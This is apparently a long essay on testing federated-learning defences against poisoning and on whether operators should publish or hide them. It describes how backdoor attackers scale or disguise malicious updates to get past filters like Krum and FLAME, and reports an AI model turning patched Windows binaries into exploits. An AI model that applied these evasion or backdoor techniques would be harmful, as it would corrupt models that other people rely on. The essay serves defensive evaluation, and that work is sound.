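Yan and colleagues conclude that the defence-aware attack has little impact, which is fair for 100 or 200 detection rounds. But elsewhere in the paper they say that ten rounds are enough in most cases, and on that basis they call the overhead of detection negligible. With ten rounds, an attacker who knew the defence and could see the honest updates cut accuracy from 79.8% to 34.6%. An operator who expects such an attacker would have to use 100 or 200 of the 1,500 training rounds for detection, and the model makes no progress in those rounds. That is ten or twenty times the overhead they call negligible, though the defence may well be worth it.

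They also considered attackers who behave well until they have earned trust, but dismissed them without an experiment. One of their reasons is that real clients often take part only once, so an attacker can't waste a round behaving well. If so, the server can't build a trust score over ten detection rounds either. Khan and colleagues raise this problem for defences that depend on a client's history, which do not suit systems that draw a few clients at a time from a large population.

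### Hammer and Anvil: an attacker who sees everything

In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), Fenaux, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and who sees every honest update before sending any malicious ones. They chose this extreme case on purpose, reasoning that a defence that withstands it will withstand any weaker attacker.

One analysis sorts backdoor attacks by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones. Filters and robust rules stop updates beyond some distance $\delta_1$, because those stand out. Removal defences, which fine-tune the global model on a little clean data after aggregation, erase backdoors planted by updates closer than some distance $\delta_2$. Used alone, the first kind of defence misses updates close to the honest ones, and the second misses those far away. With both, the attacker can succeed only between $\delta_2$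 and $\delta_1$, and no such distance exists if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 existing defences. Depending on the defence, the attacker scales updates up to the permitted limit, moves them towards the honest average until the filter accepts them, or adds the filter's score to the malicious clients' training objective. Fenaux and colleagues say in their introduction that these attacks break all the defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, but their experiments cover only seven of the defences. Two of the other six are combinations containing a part that the attacks had already defeated, and the remaining four are newer filters that they expect to fail for the same reasons as Krum. The maximum of four malicious clients also applies only to CIFAR-10, since on MNIST the attacker needed eight to break FLAME.

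They then combined six of the seven tested defences with the seventh, which fine-tunes the model on clean data equal to 4% of the training set. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Multi-Metrics scores updates by several distance measures at once. Median of means averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Needed after adding fine-tuning | Backdoor success against the combination |
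|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Norm-bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3% |

The paper calls the first three combinations "undefeated", which seems to mean that the backdoor worked less than half the time with eight malicious clients, the largest number tested. A backdoor that works on a third of inputs could still be useful to an attacker. The three combinations were also 5 to 10 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than an undefended model under attack.

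Fenaux and colleagues also tried older attacks on the three best combinations, including the two used to test FL-CLEANER. With eight malicious clients, DBA and Neurotoxin succeeded less than 4% of the time against the combination with Multi-Metrics, compared with 35.5% for the attack that used knowledge of the defence. If they had tested only DBA and Neurotoxin, they would have reported about a tenth of the success rate they found.

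### Why "undefeated" depends on the attacks tried

A tester can try only some of the possible attacks, so the worst damage measured is a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. Trying a new attack can raise that bound but not lower it. Without a proof, such as those for certified defences, nobody knows how far the bound is below the true worst case.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attacks should be close to the worst case. In their theory, an attack on a filter is optimal if it gets the largest possible deviation past the filter. A larger deviation is also harder to remove by fine-tuning, so the best attack on the filter should also be the best attack on the filter and fine-tuning combined. They can therefore reuse attacks built for the filter.

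The argument has two weak points. It applies only if the original attacks are optimal, and the one on Krum, for example, searches only a single line between two averages. It also treats distance as all that matters. Two updates of the same length can plant backdoors that differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, and Neurotoxin relies on some parameters keeping a backdoor longer than others. An attacker who knows about the fine-tuning could simulate it privately and train the backdoor to survive it. Until somebody tries this, the three combinations have been shown to withstand only attacks designed for one half of each.

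Yue and colleagues show how quickly a defence's record against existing attacks can change. They built a hybrid defence whose server holds several aggregation rules and, in each round, uses the one whose result does best on 100 reference examples. A second version needs no reference data. Across the existing attacks they tried on two image datasets, both versions kept the average loss of accuracy well below ten percentage points. The same paper introduced a new attack, Trapsetter, which increased the damage by a further 5–15%.

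Their experiments also tested centred clipping, which limits how far an update can be from a running average of past updates. It failed completely on all three datasets against an attack that exploits the same kind of average. Another defence, FreqFed, withstood two attacks separately but failed when half the malicious clients used one and half used the other. Tests that give every malicious client the same role would miss this failure, just as they would miss a decoy.

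Researchers who study evasion learned the same lesson earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), that earlier paper found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead an attacker's search without removing the model's weaknesses. Those seven defences failed, wholly or in part, once attacks were adapted to them.

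By 2020, designers routinely tested their defences with their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past 13 recent defences whose designers had tried to do this, though no single strategy would have worked on all of them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern for defences of language models. The designer's own attack is therefore better evidence than a generic one, but a more patient outsider may still find a stronger attack.

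### Can a test be too severe?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that idealised tests often overstate the danger. An attacker who needs every honest update has to wait for the slowest client and may then miss the deadline for sending malicious updates. Many attacks also assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, but real servers select clients at random. They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure that at least four of its clients are picked in a given round. When Chen and colleagues imposed practical limits, several attacks that had looked consistently strong lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

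None of this counts against assuming that the attacker knows the defence, but it does affect how to read a severe test. Holding against the attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* is strong evidence for a defence, at least for the attacks tried. But an operator of a phone keyboard learns little from a failure, because a real attacker is unlikely to see every honest update or control a fifth of the phones. Yan and colleagues' table is more useful to them because it separates knowledge of the defence from knowledge of the honest updates.

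### What to report

Carlini and colleagues included a checklist in their guide to testing defences against evasion, and much of it carries over to poisoning. They warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. For a server-side defence, a paper should report:

- **Knowledge granted.** List what the attacker knows item by item, because labels are ambiguous. Yan and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who sees the honest gradients, while Carlini and colleagues use it for one who knows the whole system.
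- **Attack objective.** State what the attack maximises and where the defence enters the calculation. For FL-CLEANER, that could be the reconstruction error or the permitted gap. If no part of the defence appears in the objective, the constraints or the search, the attack is generic.
- **Tuning effort.** Give the settings tried, the number of runs and the attacks that failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack's search to check that its success rate doesn't rise. If it does, the tester stopped too early.
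- **Signs of a weak attack.** The attack should work when the defence is switched off, and do more damage as the number of malicious clients grows. It should also work on a similar defence that is already known to be broken. A defence-aware attack should do at least as much damage as any generic one.
- **Results by knowledge level.** Show the worst result for each type of attacker, using the same defence settings as in the main comparison. In evasion, a tester can count a picture as lost if any attack fools the model on it. A poisoner has to choose one attack for a whole training run, so the tester should compare whole runs. Chen and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on ordinary inputs and how stable the attack is over time, since success in the final round alone can mislead.
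- **Released code.** Publish the code and the trained models used in the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues report that the team behind *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. Code can also resolve errors in a paper's text. As Yan and colleagues print their defence-aware attack, the malicious clients start poisoning when the gradient they receive resembles their own last update, which is exactly when they should suspect a test. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but only the code could show which version produced the results.

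## Deciding whether to publish or hide a defence in use

An operator who has tested a defence against attackers who know it still has to decide whether to publish it. Under Shannon's maxim, designers should treat their method as public while they work on it, but they don't have to publish it afterwards, so an operator can follow the maxim and still keep the filter on its server secret. Assuming that attackers know the defence means more work for the testers, but the operator can revise that assumption later, whereas it can't take back a published description.

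An operator can also choose which details of a defence to publish, such as the general method, its settings, the source code or the test results. Cryptographers already do this. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the US standards agency NIST requires a fully public description of every candidate in its cryptographic competitions, and companies then use the vetted tools inside products whose wider design they keep secret. Researchers have attacked the trimmed mean for years, so an operator who chooses it can similarly use their findings without revealing which rule its server runs. An operator who invents a rule and hides it has no outside research on that rule to use.

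### What outsiders can contribute

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) collects the security community's main arguments for openness. In 2002, Steven Bellovin and Randy Bush argued that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. People who know about a flaw can also protect themselves while they wait for a repair. Bruce Schneier wrote in 2004 that public scrutiny was the only reliable way to improve security. He recalled that before researchers routinely published bugs, software companies denied the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them, and customers bought the products believing they were secure.

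These arguments also apply to defences against poisoning. For example, outsiders could work out the possible decoy attack on FL-CLEANER from the published rule, but not from a press release saying that the server filters bad updates. A hospital deciding whether to join a group of ten also needs to know what the server's defence can withstand.

Publishing a defence does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's own caveat that open source code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws that are found. Very few people may study a filter that only one company uses. The case for openness also rests mostly on experience. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical test of it, and one would be hard to run because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if it had been open.

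### A race between good and malicious hackers

Park and Park turned one of the arguments into a game. Good hackers report any flaw they find, while malicious hackers exploit it or sell it. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a discovery, because ransoms and sales usually pay better than rewards for reporting bugs. Each hacker chooses one system to examine, or none. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs $k > 0$. If $n$ hackers examine the same system, hacker $i$ finds a flaw first with probability

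$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(s_j)},$$

where $s_i$ is the hacker's skill and $w$ is a positive function that increases with skill.

Suppose the two systems are equally valuable targets, and a hacker would gain $V$ from finding a flaw in either. If the chance of being first is $P_C$ in the closed system and $P_O$ in the open one, the hacker chooses the closed system when

$$V\,(P_C - P_O) > k.$$

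The hackers willing to pay are therefore those with the most to gain, and a disproportionate number of them are malicious. Most of the others crowd into the open system.

Park and Park study equilibria, in which no hacker would do better by changing plans. They prove that when a flaw is found, its first finder is more likely to be malicious in the closed system than in the open one. If there are enough hackers, and malicious ones are more common among those who expect the largest rewards, the overall chance that a malicious hacker finds a flaw first is also higher in the closed system. They extend the result to many systems with different values and costs.

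Park and Park also estimate how many hackers are enough when 20% are malicious. If good hackers gain half as much as malicious ones on average, between 6 and 28 are enough, depending on the cost of examining the closed system and how much skill matters. If good hackers gain 95% as much, the range is 15 to 4,303. They describe these estimates as conservative.

A simplified version of the game, with illustrative numbers, shows how much the outcome depends on the costs. It has 90 equally skilled hackers, 18 of them malicious. Finding a flaw first is worth 6 to a malicious hacker and 2 to a good one, and examining the closed system normally costs 1. Hackers take part if they expect at least to break even.

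| Costs | Who examines the open system | Chance a malicious hacker is first | Who examines the closed system | Chance a malicious hacker is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open system is free | 72 good, 13 malicious | 15% | 5 malicious | 100% |
| Open system costs 0.5 | 12 malicious | 100% | 6 malicious | 100% |
| Open system costs 0.5, but is free for nine good hackers | 9 good, 3 malicious | 25% | 6 malicious | 100% |
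| Open system is free, and nine good hackers can examine the closed one free | 63 good, 18 malicious | 22% | 9 good | 0% |

The first row uses Park and Park's assumption and gives their result. The second assumes that examining the open system takes some effort, as reading code does. To break even, a good hacker then needs a one-in-four chance of being first, but a malicious one needs only a one-in-twelve chance. Malicious hackers keep joining until the good ones give up, so openness no longer helps.

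Park and Park acknowledge that their result may fail if everyone faces a cost to examine an open system and there are very many hackers. They expect it to hold for small costs and realistic numbers of hackers, but the cost of 0.5 used here is a quarter of a good hacker's reward, which is not small. They also need only some of the good hackers, however few, to face no cost, which is plausible because people often find flaws by accident. In the third row, nine such hackers restore most of the open system's advantage. An operator who publishes a defence should therefore also make it easy to test, for example by releasing working code and promising not to sue researchers.

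In the last row, the operator keeps the system closed but gives nine good hackers free access. Malicious hackers stay away because a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 6 is worth less than their cost of 1. The closed system is now safer than the open one. Park and Park's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that examining a closed system costs good and malicious hackers the same. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of private testing, since nine invited testers may share the same blind spots and the operator may suppress what they report. It still shows that giving the right people access could provide much of the benefit of openness.

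The game also assumes that malicious hackers have more to gain than good ones, which is less clear for poisoning than for ordinary software. A researcher who breaks a defence can publish a paper, while an attacker who spoils a keyboard app's predictions may gain very little. If good hackers valued the discovery more, they would be the ones willing to pay to examine the closed system.

### When repairs are slow

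Park and Park compare systems by who finds a flaw first, but do not model what happens next. With ordinary software, a good hacker's report usually leads to a patch. A report about a defence against poisoning may show that an aggregation rule fails before anyone has a better one. The operator can change the rule on one server without updating millions of phones, but this won't remove a backdoor already in the model. Removing it may require going back to an earlier copy and training again.

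Suppose an operator trains and uses a model for 24 months with a defence that has a serious flaw. If the operator publishes the defence, attackers start exploiting the flaw after one month and researchers report it after three. If the operator hides the defence, attackers need six months, but the operator doesn't notice the attack until month 18. These times are invented, but they show that the better choice depends on whether the operator can repair the flaw. With immediate repair, attackers exploit the flaw for two months if the defence is published and 12 if it is hidden. Without repair, they exploit it for 23 months if the defence is published and 18 if it is hidden.

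| Time to repair the flaw | Months of exposure if published | Months of exposure if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 13 |
| 6 months | 8 | 18 |
| 16 months | 18 | 18 |
| No repair possible | 23 | 18 |

Publishing is much better than hiding when repairs are quick, but worse when repairs are impossible. Souly and colleagues argue that publicity about poisoning helps defenders, which likewise depends on defenders acting on the information. Withdrawing the model counts as a repair here, so even an operator with no better defence can benefit from an early report.

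Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security because its flaws, like those in biosecurity, are hard to fix. Marks drew on Jeff Kaufman's comparison of the two fields. Computer security already allows some delay through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it later so that the developer has time to respond. For a poisoning defence, that delay might have to last a whole training run.

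### What secrecy can buy

Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what it does. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that the benefit of hiding a system depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and whether they share what they learn.

By Swire's criteria, hiding an aggregation rule helps some operators much more than others. An attacker who receives the global model in two consecutive rounds can compare the two versions for signs of the rule. If ten hospitals all take part in every round, a malicious one can do this almost immediately. But if a server picks 50 phones at random from a large population and the attacker controls 0.01% of them, the attacker receives two consecutive models only about once in 40,000 rounds. Most training runs would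 finish before then, although a former employee could still quickly reveal the rule.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, makes a more ambitious case for obscurity. Cryptographers no longer assume that attackers have unlimited computing power, but they still assume that attackers will find any attack that exists. Real attackers have to invent and program their attacks. Pavlovic proposes measuring the computation needed to derive an attack from a system's description, which the paper calls logical complexity, and building systems where it is high. This is compatible with Shannon's maxim, because Pavlovic assumes the attacker can read the system's code. However, the proposal is a definition and a research programme, without a system that anyone could deploy.

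Pavlovic also argues that defenders can benefit from watching attackers. In a simple game, two players push against each other's borders. If the defender only pushes back, the attacker can see where the border is weakest and attack there. A defender who gives up a little ground can lure the attacker to a place where the defender sees each move coming. Pavlovic concludes that this defender wins in the long run if it starts with enough territory, but the result is for an attacker who takes every bait.

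A server could test a suspicious client by sending it a separate copy of the model and watching what the client does. This works only while the attacker can't recognise the test. RECESS, which tests clients with false aggregates, has this weakness if it uses only a few detection rounds. Keeping such a test secret can therefore help a lot, at least until the attacker learns of it.

Machine learning researchers have proposed other measures of this kind, which some call disinformation. An operator can collect training data at varied times and places, use models that are hard to copy, restrict access to the model and its data, or randomise the model's outputs. Varying the collection times could hinder an attacker who plans to alter a web page just before a company downloads it. Restricting access to the model does not work in federated learning, because clients need the model to train. Attackers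 have also got around hidden gradients by training a substitute model and attacking that.

Laboratory evidence that secrecy protects learning systems is mixed. Wei and colleagues' attacker did somewhat worse without knowing the rule, but PoisonedFL succeeded without that knowledge, and Carlini extracted AI-Guardian's secret through queries. These experiments measured damage or counted queries, but none measured how long secrecy delayed real attackers, which is what an operator would most like to know.

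Pavlovic uses DVDs as an example of commercial secrecy. Every disc has to contain the key that decrypts it, so the copy protection depends on most people not knowing where to look. From time to time somebody works it out, and the industry responds with new features or lawsuits. An operator who relies on a hidden defence similarly needs a budget for replacing the secret whenever it gets out.

### AI companies' arguments for secrecy

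Hall and colleagues examine several reasons that AI companies and others give for limiting disclosure. One is that companies will invest less if competitors can copy their algorithms and data. Hall and colleagues reply that the computer industry made similar predictions, and that growing openness about security doesn't seem to have crippled it. Another is that disclosure helps people misuse AI. They point to encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects journalists and dissidents. A third is that openness slows companies down. They reply that the security community learned from serious failures to spend more time on outside testing.

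These replies show that the objections are familiar, but an analogy can't establish how much a particular disclosure would harm an AI company. An operator may have a good commercial reason to hide a filter, but that doesn't show that hiding it makes the model safer. The argument about misuse mostly concerns the release of powerful models, and few people could do harm with a filter for federated updates except by attacking servers that use it.

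Hall and colleagues identify four differences between AI and ordinary security. Two of them, the role of training data and the use of measures that people can game, bear directly on hiding a defence. Security engineers can usually publish a system's design without its users' data, but a model's behaviour depends on training data that may be private. This is a reason to describe the validation set a server uses in a poisoning defence without releasing the examples.

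Many AI systems also optimise a measure, and people may game it once they know it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful just because people know how it works. Attackers may also game the score used by a poisoning filter such as FL-CLEANER, but a tester who follows the maxim will already have tried this. If the filter fails that test, the operator knows that the filter depends on attackers not knowing the score.

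Hall and colleagues also criticise AI companies whose terms of service forbid or discourage research into vulnerabilities. An operator can keep a defence confidential and still let outsiders test it. Forbidding such tests deters people who obey the terms but not attackers, who ignore them.

### AI-assisted reverse engineering

Obscurity has often worked because few people had the skill to reverse engineer a product, which means working out how it functions by examining it. In September 2026, Antipov reported in *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»* ("AI is finally destroying 'security through obscurity'") that AI was removing this barrier. The article draws on a piece in The Register and on an experiment that Anthropic published in June.

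In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could exploit flaws that a vendor had patched but many users had not. For 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the models received the compiled code before and after the patch, but no source code. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, at a total cost of about \$2,200. It turned eight into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about \$2,000 each. In an older analysis that Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

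They ran a similar test on 18 flaws in Firefox, whose source code is public. The same model triggered 14 of them and built eight working attacks. The two sets of flaws differ too much for a precise comparison, and Xiao and colleagues consider closed-source software substantially harder to attack. Still, the model managed to attack Windows without its source code.

The models received Microsoft's description of each flaw, a reconstruction of the code and a list of the functions the patch had changed. The experiment therefore measures how quickly AI can exploit a flaw that the vendor has in effect pointed out. It doesn't show that AI can figure out a system the attacker has never seen.

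Other evidence suggests that obfuscation, the practice of making code deliberately hard to read, is now a weaker defence but still has some value. A customer told the security company Quarkslab that AI had made obfuscation useless. Quarkslab then gave AI agents a series of increasingly hardened programs and asked them to recover hidden text. It concluded that such customers were "not right, but not entirely wrong either". Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a continuing arms race in which language models also help to obfuscate code.

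Infosecurity Magazine gives firewalls and other network devices as an example of closed code that has already failed. It cites a 2025 Verizon report that exploitation of flaws in these devices rose eight-fold in a year. The increase shows that closed code didn't keep attackers out, but not whether open devices would have done better.

AI also lets unskilled people carry out attacks. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) points out that most current AI systems can carry out cyberattacks with little prompting. Unskilled attackers often don't belong to a profession whose norms might restrain them. A secret that only needed to stop such attackers, as with DVDs, has therefore lost much of its value.

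How much AI helps an attacker uncover a poisoning defence depends on what the attacker can access. Microsoft gives every customer a compiled copy of Windows, but a federated server doesn't send its aggregation code to the clients. An attacker can use AI to reverse-engineer the app on a phone and find any checks that run there. In federated learning without a central server, the attacker can also recover the aggregation rule, because every client runs it. When the rule stays on a server, the attacker still has to infer it from the global models or obtain a leaked copy. AI can make it easy to write a separate attack for each of eight likely rules, which reduces the value of hiding which one is in use, but it can't make the server select a malicious client more often.

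Repair seems to be improving more slowly than attack. Antipov reports that the software company 1Password generated 6,080 AI-written patches for six recently disclosed flaws. Only 26% fully fixed the problem without significantly changing how the program behaved, while 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Park and Park expect AI to strengthen their result, since good hackers may lose interest if nobody fixes what they report. But slow repairs weaken the practical case for openness, because who finds a flaw first matters less if the flaw stays open for months either way.

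### Testing openly and planning for a leak

An operator can make a sensible decision without settling the general argument about obscurity. The operator can first test the defence against an attacker who has its full description and settings, and use that result to decide whether the defence is good enough. They can then repeat the test with an attacker who doesn't know the description or settings, keeping everything else the same. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much protection secrecy adds.

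Yan and colleagues tested RECESS against an attacker who could see honest updates. With ten detection rounds, the attacker's knowledge of the defence lowered the model's accuracy by 45 percentage points. With 100 rounds, it lowered accuracy by only three points. An operator who uses 100 rounds can therefore publish the method at little risk and benefit from outside scrutiny. One who uses ten depends heavily on secrecy and should either run more rounds or accept that the model may fail once attackers learn the method.

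The operator can keep details of the defence secret as an extra layer of protection if secrecy helps. Invited testers should still see the whole defence and be free to report that it doesn't work. The operator should also write down who knows the details, how an attacker might infer them and when they will stop mattering. Once a training run is over, for instance, the operator could publish a rule that protected it, unless the next run depends on keeping that rule hidden.

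The operator should prepare for a leak before training starts by having a second defence that has passed the same full-knowledge test, arranging to keep copies of the model from before any likely attack, and deciding who can stop the training. Switching to the second defence protects only later rounds, so someone also has to check the current model for damage and decide how far to roll it back.
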